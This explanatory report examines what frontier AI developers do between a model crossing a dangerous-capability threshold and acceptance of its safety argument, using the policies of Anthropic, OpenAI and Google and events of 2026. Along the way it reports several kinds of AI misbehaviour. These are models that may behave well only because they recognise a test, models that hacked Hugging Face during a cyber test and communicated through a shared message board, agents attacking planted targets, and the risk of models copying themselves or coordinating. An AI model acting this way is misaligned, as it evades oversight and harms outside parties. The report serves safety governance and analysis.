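# What AI developers may do after a capability threshold is crossed and before the safety argument is finished

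## What the interim period is and why it arises

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many publish a policy for handling catastrophic risks, which may be called a frontier safety framework, preparedness framework or responsible scaling policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. The details vary considerably, but the basic steps are similar. The developer trains a model and tests it for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. If the model reaches a stated level of one of these abilities, the developer has to build stronger safeguards, write an argument that they are strong enough, and get someone with authority to accept it.

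Those last steps take weeks or longer. The model already exists during that time, and the developer has to decide whether to keep training it, let staff work with it, offer it to customers or leave it alone.

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers new duties for the developer. For example, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Because the threshold is defined by ability, a model can cross it and still be safe to use, provided the safeguards around it work.

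A *safety argument* is the document meant to establish that they do. The standard account for AI is Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, who use the engineers' term "safety case" and define it as an argument, laid out step by step and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting and use. (Anthropic has used "affirmative case" for much the same thing.) It has four parts:

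- an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million
- the argument that the system meets the objective
- the evidence for each step
- a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds

A safety argument has a limited scope. An argument that a model is safe for fifty employees to use on isolated machines does not show that it is safe to release to the public, and an argument about the current version may no longer hold after further training.

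Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites have long used safety cases, and Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that they are becoming more prominent in the policies of leading AI developers. Critics think a safety case can give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

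The *interim period* begins when a threshold counts as crossed, which companies and legislators define differently, and ends when someone accepts the required safety argument. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run "early warning evaluations" and compare the results with an alert threshold, meant to warn them before the model reaches the dangerous level. If the model reaches that threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. The company then tests the safeguards, assesses the remaining risk (using a safety case for its most serious thresholds) and decides whether that risk is acceptable.

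The person who accepts the safety argument usually works for the developer. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company replaced in February 2026, gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer and required them to share it with the board before going ahead.

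### Two kinds of safety argument

A developer can argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. Or it can grant that the model has or may have the ability, and argue that the model will still do no serious harm.

Anthropic's 2025 policy put the two into separate documents. The first, a Capability Report, had to explain why the model was still well short of the threshold. Staff had to map the likely routes to catastrophe, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful help from it. They ran these tests on versions without safety training, since a model that refuses to answer may still be able to give the answer. They also had to forecast, informally, whether further training would change the results before the next round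 of testing.

The second document, a Safeguards Report, assumed that the model had the ability. To release a model above the biological-weapons threshold, Anthropic had to show that it had several layers of defence, that attackers with realistic access and resources were very unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model, and that the company would quickly find and block new ways around those defences. A parallel report covered how to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft.

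The second argument is needed because the burden of proof is on the developer. Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. A developer who cannot show that the model lacks the ability must base the claim of safety on something else, and safeguards are the main option. This applies even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. Anthropic committed to treating a model as over the threshold whenever it could not make the case for inability, and warned that there might be "a substantial period" in which the company could not rule out the danger even though the model was not demonstrably close to the threshold.

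On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. For the more than three weeks in between, the company was strengthening safeguards against an ability it had not yet confirmed the model had.

Such cases will probably become more common, because inability arguments get harder to make as models improve. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In effect, Anthropic had started on the second argument while still making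 the first, which seems a sensible hedge.

The second argument, however, is harder to support. Buhl and colleagues list three forms: that control measures would stop the model from causing serious harm (control), that the model reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified that it will not cause harm (deference). In 2024 they found no well-established methods for supporting any of the three. One reason is that a capable model may behave well during a test because it recognises the test. Developers have gained experience since then, but they still have to make this harder argument when a mistake would do the most harm.

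### Why the gap is hard to avoid

A developer could in principle have the safety argument ready on the day the model crosses the threshold. Several things get in the way.

The decisive tests come late because training keeps changing what a model can do. A developer can test early versions, but a clean result halfway through is weak evidence about the finished model. Google checks for material changes in capability when a round of post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable one) is complete. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month just to test a model comprehensively and decide whether it had crossed the threshold.

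Developers also need to test safeguards on the model they are meant to protect, because results can change a lot from one model to the next, as OpenAI's figures for Astra show. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The newer model did better on both tests, but nobody could have predicted its results from Sol's, and the next model could just as easily do worse.

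Developers may also not have decided which safeguards to build when a model crosses a threshold. Google reserves the right to choose specific measures only once a model reaches the relevant capability level, because it says it cannot always foresee what models beyond the current frontier will need. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes and left the matching safeguards to a future update. Stelling and colleagues found that companies across the industry tend to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them beforehand. A list drawn up two years early might well be wrong, but a developer that leaves safeguards unspecified has to work them out when it already has the model.

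The developer writes and reviews the safety argument last. Buhl and colleagues recommend that different parts of the company write the argument, review it and try to break it. They warn that without capable reviewers, a safety case can suffer badly from errors and confirmation bias. Doing such a review properly takes time.

The process took four weeks for Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). That was probably quick, because much of what OpenAI needed was already in place. It had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first released a model that it treated as "High", the level below Critical. The process would presumably take longer for a danger against which a developer had built no safeguards.

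Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers sketch the safety argument and begin gathering documents when they plan a training run, then build the argument up as training proceeds. Some safeguards, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, are far easier to apply at that stage, and a sketch can expose missing evidence while there is still time to collect it. Nuclear power regulators commonly comment on early drafts. Some tests must still wait for a finished model, but starting early should leave less to do after them.

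The second is a commitment not to deploy future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. The paper counts as deployment both releasing a system to some users and applying it to some real-world tasks, so on a literal reading the developer's own staff could not use the model for such tasks either. Buhl and colleagues accept that if nobody yet knows how to write an adequate safety case for a very dangerous model, the developer must wait until somebody does, which leaves the interim period with no natural end.

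### Four courses of action

In the meantime, a developer has four broad options. It can continue training, either to improve the same model or to build the next one with its help. It can use the model internally, for instance to write code or run experiments. It can release the model with provisional safeguards, to selected users or to everyone. Or it can pause.

Releasing a model, using it internally and training it expose different people to different risks. Release gives outsiders a chance to misuse the model. Internal use keeps outsiders from using it, but may give a poorly understood system access to the company's code and networks. Training is also risky when the model can run programs and reach the internet during the process, and more capable weights are a more attractive target for theft.

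A developer can therefore decide on each activity separately and revise one decision without changing the others. In the following invented timeline, a company finds on day 0 that it cannot rule out that its model has a dangerous level of skill in biology.

| Day | Event | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Threshold counts as crossed | Largest run stops, small runs go on | Safety team only, on isolated machines | None |
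| 14 | Stronger protection for the weights is ready | Largest run resumes | All research staff, with monitoring | None |
| 30 | Provisional filters block most biology questions | Continues | No change | Twenty vetted hospitals |
| 55 | Reviewers accept the safety argument for general release | Continues | No change | Any paying customer |

On day 20, this company is training at full speed and using the model internally with monitoring, but withholding it from customers. Asking whether the company has "paused" isn't useful, because the answer depends on which of these activities is meant.

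OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 was similarly mixed. It was worried about the finding on Astra and about an earlier incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems while taking a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. The company restarted a large run on August 28, days before it released Astra, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at launch.

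Company rules draw similar distinctions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment. For models that could speed up AI research, it extends the requirement to high-risk internal use but not to further development. The separate requirement to protect the weights does apply to development.

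### The Seoul commitments

The closest thing to a common promise about this is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments are voluntary, and the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

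*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024) commits each company to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. If a model meets or exceeds a threshold, the company may develop and deploy it further only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold.

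That wording covers a developer that knows whether its safeguards will work, but during the interim period the developer does not yet know. The text sets no time limit for finding out and leaves the assessment to the company. Later policies did little to tighten this. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development, often without making clear who makes the final decision. Anthropic has since withdrawn its earlier, firmer promise to pause.

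## Deciding when a threshold counts as crossed

A developer's new duties begin when someone declares that a model has crossed a threshold, and at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that person works for the company. The company also decides when to test, how to interpret an unclear result and whether to act on a forecast. Each of these choices can move the start of the interim period by weeks or months.

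Four kinds of event can start it:

| Starting event | Evidence needed | Who declares it | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed crossing | Tests and expert judgement showing that the model has the ability | Company leaders, advised by safety staff | None, unless safeguards already exist |
| Failure to rule out a crossing | Results too high or too unclear to support an inability argument | Company leaders, advised by safety staff | Some, if the model turns out to lack the ability |
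| Early-warning result | A score above an alert level that lies below the threshold | Staff who run the tests | Depends on the size of the gap and the speed of progress |
| Forecast | Trends and predictions about later models | Company leaders | Possibly months, since the model may not exist yet |

Weak or ambiguous test results delay the start if a company waits for a confirmed crossing, but bring it forward if the company has to rule a crossing out. Starting early risks false alarms, in which the company could spend weeks building safeguards for a model that never needed them.

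### Anthropic's 2025 procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, had the most explicit published rules for deciding when a threshold counted as crossed. Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met this description if its effective compute had risen fourfold or if six months' worth of later improvements had accumulated.

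*Effective compute* combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. A model trained with twice as much computing power as another, by methods that are twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute. Anthropic planned to estimate it from the model's performance on relevant tasks, such as coding and science. The six-month rule covered improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting or extra training on particular tasks. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no way to measure their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, could also order full tests at any time. If none of these conditions applied, the model needed no further testing.

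Once a model qualified, Anthropic aimed to finish full testing and reach a decision within a month, but this was not a deadline. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer did not accept the case that the model lacked the capability, the company presumed that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic would then move up to the next set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and check whether the model needed a higher level.

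Anthropic expected a "substantial period" of uncertainty, which can arise because a company may lose confidence that a model is harmless long before it sees the model do anything dangerous. For example, the model may pass all the easier tests before anyone has run the harder ones. The presumption puts safeguards in place during that period, and Anthropic used it in May 2025 when it activated ASL-3 provisionally. If the model lacks the ability, the company has added safeguards earlier than it needed to, but they will be ready for the next model, which may well have it.

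As an early warning, the policy also set a checkpoint below the threshold for automated AI research: the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that checkpoint. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger protections were ready.

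Even so, the period could begin late. Suppose a model passes a full round of tests, and a month later someone finds a way of prompting it that brings out a dangerous ability. If effective compute has not risen fourfold, the next compulsory round could be five months away, and the decision could come a month later. Anthropic tried to account for this by asking staff to leave a margin for improvements in the months after testing, but conceded that such improvements were very difficult to estimate.

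Anthropic originally tested every three months. It changed the interval to six months in October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, and explained that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. That is a fair reason, since a rushed test can miss an ability. But the change also doubled the time a model could be past a threshold before a test was required.

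### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A product launch can also put pressure on the decision. In 2025, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Anthropic's safety staff had raised concerns about biological weapons only days before the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February. Anthropic had to check whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, which was the threshold for its stricter ASL-3 protections. It decided within days and released the model under its ordinary protections, ASL-2. In May, all of Anthropic's models were still under ASL-2.

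The policy at the time already had the fourfold and six-month rules, and already required Anthropic to make the case that a model was well short of the threshold. A decision made in days can still be sound, because a late concern may need only a few extra checks on top of earlier tests. But if Anthropic had been unable to make its case, it would have needed ASL-3 protections immediately, days before a launch. It would have had to postpone the release or quickly find substitutes for those protections, and the people weighing the evidence would have known that.

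### OpenAI and Google

Under its April 2025 framework, the newest it has published, OpenAI runs automated tests with preset scores that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. It can follow these with more thorough tests, and its internal safety leaders judge the results. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was working on a replacement for the framework.

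Astra's interim period can be counted from August 7, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a crossing, or from September 1, when it confirmed one. The model was released 27 days after the first date and two days after the second. OpenAI worked from the earlier date, which was the safer choice. Waiting for confirmation would have left it two days to strengthen its safeguards unless it delayed the release. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds, so the company had less guidance on what to build than it would have had at a lower level.

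Google relies on early warnings. How much time they leave for planning depends on the distance between the alert threshold and the dangerous level, and on how fast the company's models improve. For example, if the dangerous level is one doubling of effective compute above the alert threshold, and Google's models double their effective compute every three months, the company has about three months to plan. But if its next model has four times the effective compute of the last, that model may already be above both levels when Google first tests it, and the company gets no warning.

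Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because it could not predict with confidence how large a buffer it needed. An alert level is still useful without such a prediction, but nobody can promise that it leaves enough time.

Google's alert also doesn't bring the required safeguards into force by itself, because the company's assessment and response plan come first. An outsider could date the start of the interim period from the alert, the assessment or the plan. A company under pressure could delay that start for as long as it liked by continuing to call its work "assessment".

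### What replaced Anthropic's schedule

Anthropic dropped its fourfold and six-month rules when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier and discusses whether Anthropic believes it has crossed any of its thresholds.

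Anthropic publishes a separate analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals that its developer did not intend) or from automated research.

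Those 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination, which has no separate deadline. If the company takes two months to decide and publishes four weeks later, it has followed the rule. It only has to answer the question by its next regular report. The 2025 clock started once measured performance rose or enough time passed, and both are harder to delay.

The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2025 Anthropic had to show that a model was below the threshold, but now it reports whether it believes a model has crossed one. The threshold for misaligned systems keeps some of the earlier caution, because it applies once it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. For automated research, Anthropic has to determine that the threshold has been met.

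The new system has the advantage of requiring Anthropic to explain its reasoning regularly, and to get an outside review if a heavily redacted report covers a model above the automated-research threshold. But the reviewer sees the report after Anthropic has drafted it, which is too late to move the start date much earlier.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, plausibly in large part because of automation.

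A dramatic speed-up means that the rate of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate. If effective compute normally rises ninefold in a year, a doubled rate means a rise of about 81-fold (9 × 9). The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The policy requires only that the company "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can start the period.

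In August 2026, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it estimated just under two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes another line from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

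METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated from one of the company's own indicators that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

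Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold on November 10, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares. It based the declaration on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the successive versions of the filing and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

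The start date for this one threshold depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule for starting the period | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An outside reviewer later finds it plausible that models had crossed | July 15 or before |
| The company privately calls a crossing plausible | August |
| The company warns that it "may imminently meet" the threshold | November 2 |
| The company declares the threshold met | November 10 |

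Under the 2025 presumption, the private statement in August would probably have been enough to count the threshold as crossed, because a company that finds a crossing plausible has not ruled it out. The comparison is loose because the 2025 policy defined its research thresholds differently. Under the current rules, the period began in November, nearly four months after the date that METR examined.

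Outsiders cannot check the facts that determine whether this was early or late. If no current model has crossed the threshold, the forecast gave Anthropic time to prepare. But the company admitted in its November filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own progress until after it had happened. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

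That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the company as the only party that can both see the evidence and decide the date. One remedy would be to start the period on the day the company's records first describe a crossing as plausible, and to let a reviewer with access to those records confirm the date. The company could still keep the evidence confidential.

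## Continuing or halting training

Once the interim period begins, the developer's most urgent decision is usually whether to continue training, because a run may already be under way. That run could be a late stage of training for the model that crossed the threshold or an early stage for its successor. Customers can't use either model yet, so the developer has reason to stop only if training can do harm before release.

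### Harm before release

The most familiar danger is that someone steals the model's weights and runs it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Longer training makes a stolen copy more capable. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests gives limited protection. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) would probably make safeguards easy to bypass or remove.

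A developer can also lose control of a model without any theft. Models in training now run programs, use tools and sometimes reach the internet. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models could use what amounted to a shared message board. The company noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Better protection of the weights would probably not have prevented either event. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate defences for research, internal use and release. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments).

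Training can carry a model past a second threshold while the company is still dealing with the first. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy had a second, higher biological-weapons threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. The security standard for the lower threshold didn't cover governments that specifically target Anthropic, because the company expected further tests to confirm that the model would be of little use to them. If more training makes the model useful to such governments, Anthropic needs to protect the weights from them, which the lower standard doesn't require.

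### Anthropic's training clause

The 2025 policy, version 2.2, contained an unusually precise rule on when to stop training. It worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic finds that a model needs the ASL-3 Security Standard, which the company does not yet meet.
2. It tracks the capabilities of any newer model in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and compares them with those of the model that set off the duty.
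3. If the newer model has at least as much effective compute as the older one, Anthropic pauses its training.
4. Training resumes once Anthropic has implemented the security standard and established that it is sufficient for the newer model. The company does not have to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which covers misuse by customers and staff, before it resumes.

Suppose a company learns that model A has crossed the threshold on the day it starts to train model B. It plans to train B with the same methods and four times as much computing power, used at a steady rate over 120 days. B will reach A's level on day 30, and the company must pause training then if its security work isn't finished. If the work takes 20 days, no pause is needed, but if it takes 75 days, the company must pause for 45 days.

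The pause therefore depends on how early the company started its security work. Anthropic expected the security standard to require about 5–10% of its employees to do security or closely related work, and a company can't arrange that in a week. Under the standard, the model weights had to be protected against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard also called for independent testing by expert hackers.

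The clause was stricter than Anthropic's fourfold rule for testing, since the pause applied as soon as the new model matched the old one. The stricter rule makes sense because Anthropic already knew, or could not rule out, that a model of that strength was dangerous. A gap of up to fourfold is tolerable when the last model was well below the threshold, but much less so once a model has crossed it.

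Policy 2.2 focused too much on pretraining. The clause opened with a general promise not to train models of comparable or greater capability, but Anthropic planned to keep it by monitoring pretraining. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, can also add a lot of capability. Read narrowly, the clause would have allowed the company to keep improving model A while model B was on hold.

Until it could meet the security standard, Anthropic also had to protect the weights it already had. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a temporary measure that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. Anthropic promised to delete the weights if no such measure was good enough, though it expected this to be rare. These rules ended in February 2026, when the company replaced the policy with one under which promises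 to stop depend partly on competitors.

### Whether security is enough

Anthropic put the rule that security alone was sufficient for training to continue in a footnote, without explaining it. The rule probably reflects the fact that the Deployment Standard protects against misuse by people with access to a model, and a model in training has very few users. If nobody can steal the model, a would-be weapons maker gains nothing from it.

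Halting training could also be impractical, because much of what makes a model refuse dangerous requests comes from training. A company that had to finish its release safeguards before training further might be unable to finish them.

This reasoning works well for biological weapons, where the danger comes from people, but less well for models that automate AI research. Anthropic's first research threshold was full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work. For models that crossed it, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard and an affirmative case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The footnote allowed training to continue on security alone "regardless of whether the ASL-3 Deployment Standard is satisfied", and did not mention the affirmative case. Elsewhere, the policy allowed training above a threshold once Anthropic had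 met all the required safeguards, which suggests that the affirmative case had to come first. A company under pressure would have been tempted to follow the footnote and continue training without the affirmative case.

Security against theft gives some protection against a misaligned model, because strict access controls and isolated networks also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. But they do little to stop a model from misusing access its developer has deliberately given it, or to stop several models from coordinating inside a training environment.

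The condition that security be "sufficient for the model" helps with second thresholds because the company must consider how dangerous the newer model is. But it has to judge this partway through training, when test results are weak evidence about the finished model.

A better condition for resuming training would be meeting the security standard and making a short safety argument about the training run itself. The argument would cover which tools the model can use, what it can access, who monitors it, and how much more capable it might become before the next test. This would take much less work than an argument for general release because its scope is much narrower.

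Halting training also has drawbacks. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) considers a rule that would bar developers from training the next checkpoint (a saved version of a model) until they had tested the current one for a fixed period. annawang rejects that version because developers would have an incentive to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because delaying training would create an "algorithmic overhang", in which methods keep improving during the halt and capabilities jump when training resumes.

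The worry about checkpoints applies less to policy 2.2, because Anthropic's pause depended on measured capability and not on whether the company had submitted anything. The overhang is harder to avoid, because researchers may keep working during a halt. The model they train afterwards will then be better than the one they would have trained before it, and the company may have less experience with models in between.

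### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI's April 2025 framework goes further than policy 2.2 at the Critical level by requiring safeguards during development against misuse as well as theft. It also requires the company to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Read alone, the halt clause would let OpenAI restart training once it had "specified" safeguards, even if none were working yet. A company can specify a safeguard by writing down what it will build, but building and testing it may take months. The general requirement for safeguards during development should prevent such an early restart, but it would be much safer if the halt clause itself required tested safeguards before training resumed.

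The clause also falls short of the standard that Stelling and colleagues used in their December 2025 study of company frameworks. Under that standard, a company that can't achieve the controls it needs should pause development or deployment until it has implemented them. The researchers, mostly from the nonprofit SaferAI, drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored twelve frameworks on every criterion and gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each score.

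Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues discuss the promise to pause under risk analysis and evaluation, where this hypothetical company would have scored 39%, its lowest result in the study's four areas.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect practice. They also acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company would fail to stop in an emergency, and better evidence that outsiders couldn't tell in advance whether it would stop. The top score is also out of date, because Anthropic has since replaced the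 policy that earned it.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 left unclear how it interprets its own clause. After its partial halt, the company restarted a large run four days before confirming that Astra was Critical. By the time it formally designated a model as Critical, it had already chosen Astra's safeguards, and little remained to be halted under the clause.

OpenAI did better than its clause required in one important way, because it gave the Hugging Face incident as a reason for slowing down. That incident was an actual loss of control involving models that had not crossed a threshold, so a rule tied only to thresholds would have ignored it. OpenAI's other reason, the evidence about Astra, did concern a threshold.

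### How much extra capability a delay in stopping allows

Companies often need weeks to decide whether to stop training, and past growth rates give a rough estimate of how much effective compute increases in that time. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If growth is steady at that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 35^(*d*/365) over *d* days.

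At that rate, effective compute grows by about a third (a factor of 1.34) in 30 days and by a factor of 2.4 in 90 days. A fourfold increase, which would have required Anthropic to run a full round of tests, takes 142 days.

Growth is probably faster now. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point to an OpenAI graph that shows "remarkable acceleration" in pretraining results over the past year or so. The best starting point for estimating the increase is METR's calculation that Anthropic's progress was 1.97 times its baseline rate this summer. That factor describes one company and one indicator, and it has to be multiplied by an assumed baseline. The table below uses two baselines, the old 35-fold rate and a ninefold rate in case the baseline has slowed because training runs have become too expensive to keep growing at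 the old pace.

| Assumption | Growth per year | 30 days | Six weeks | 90 days | Time to quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 average | 35-fold | 1.34 | 1.51 | 2.40 | 142 days |
| Ninefold baseline, 1.97 times as fast | 76-fold | 1.43 | 1.65 | 2.91 | 117 days |
| 35-fold baseline, 1.97 times as fast | about 1,100-fold | 1.78 | 2.24 | 5.62 | 72 days |

At the fastest rate, a company that takes three months to finish its safety argument could by then have a model with more than five times the effective compute. An argument about the original model would have little bearing on the new one. At the slowest rate, a month's delay has a fairly modest effect, though it could still matter if the model was already close to a second threshold.

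These figures describe a company's best model over time, so they include gains from better methods and more chips, but a single run adds compute at a roughly constant rate. In the earlier example, model B would double its effective compute between day 30 and day 60, but add only a third between day 90 and day 120. Another month of training therefore increases effective compute by a much larger proportion early in a run than near the end.

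The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much safeguards slow progress. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that applied to all of a company's training, the same chips would do about 17% less of it. The company would make up the loss in 19 days at 35-fold yearly growth, and in under ten at the fastest rate. A safeguard of this kind delays progress less than a month's halt does, and it protects every later run.

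### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay proactive and wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, noted that the delay came weeks after Anthropic had declared its automated-research threshold met. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but thinks companies need to slow down enough to get through the current period safely.

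Under policy 2.2, better security would have been enough for Anthropic to restart training. This time Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", so the condition also covers danger from the model itself. In January, Anthropic itself will judge whether it has made enough progress, and it will extend the delay if it has not.

Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) cites a footnote in which Amodei said that smaller-scale research and development was continuing and would recover some of the lost time, but nowhere near all of it.

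Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this. The staff transfers count against it, since Anthropic would not have needed to take so many people off its core work just to rename a gap in its schedule.

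Even a genuine delay may not slow progress much. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days in the group's model, about 6% of the delay's length. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

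The estimate is so low because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve their training methods and use existing models in their research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to study a waiting period before new models may help with research. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. When the delayed run begins, it can use the better methods researchers found in the meantime.

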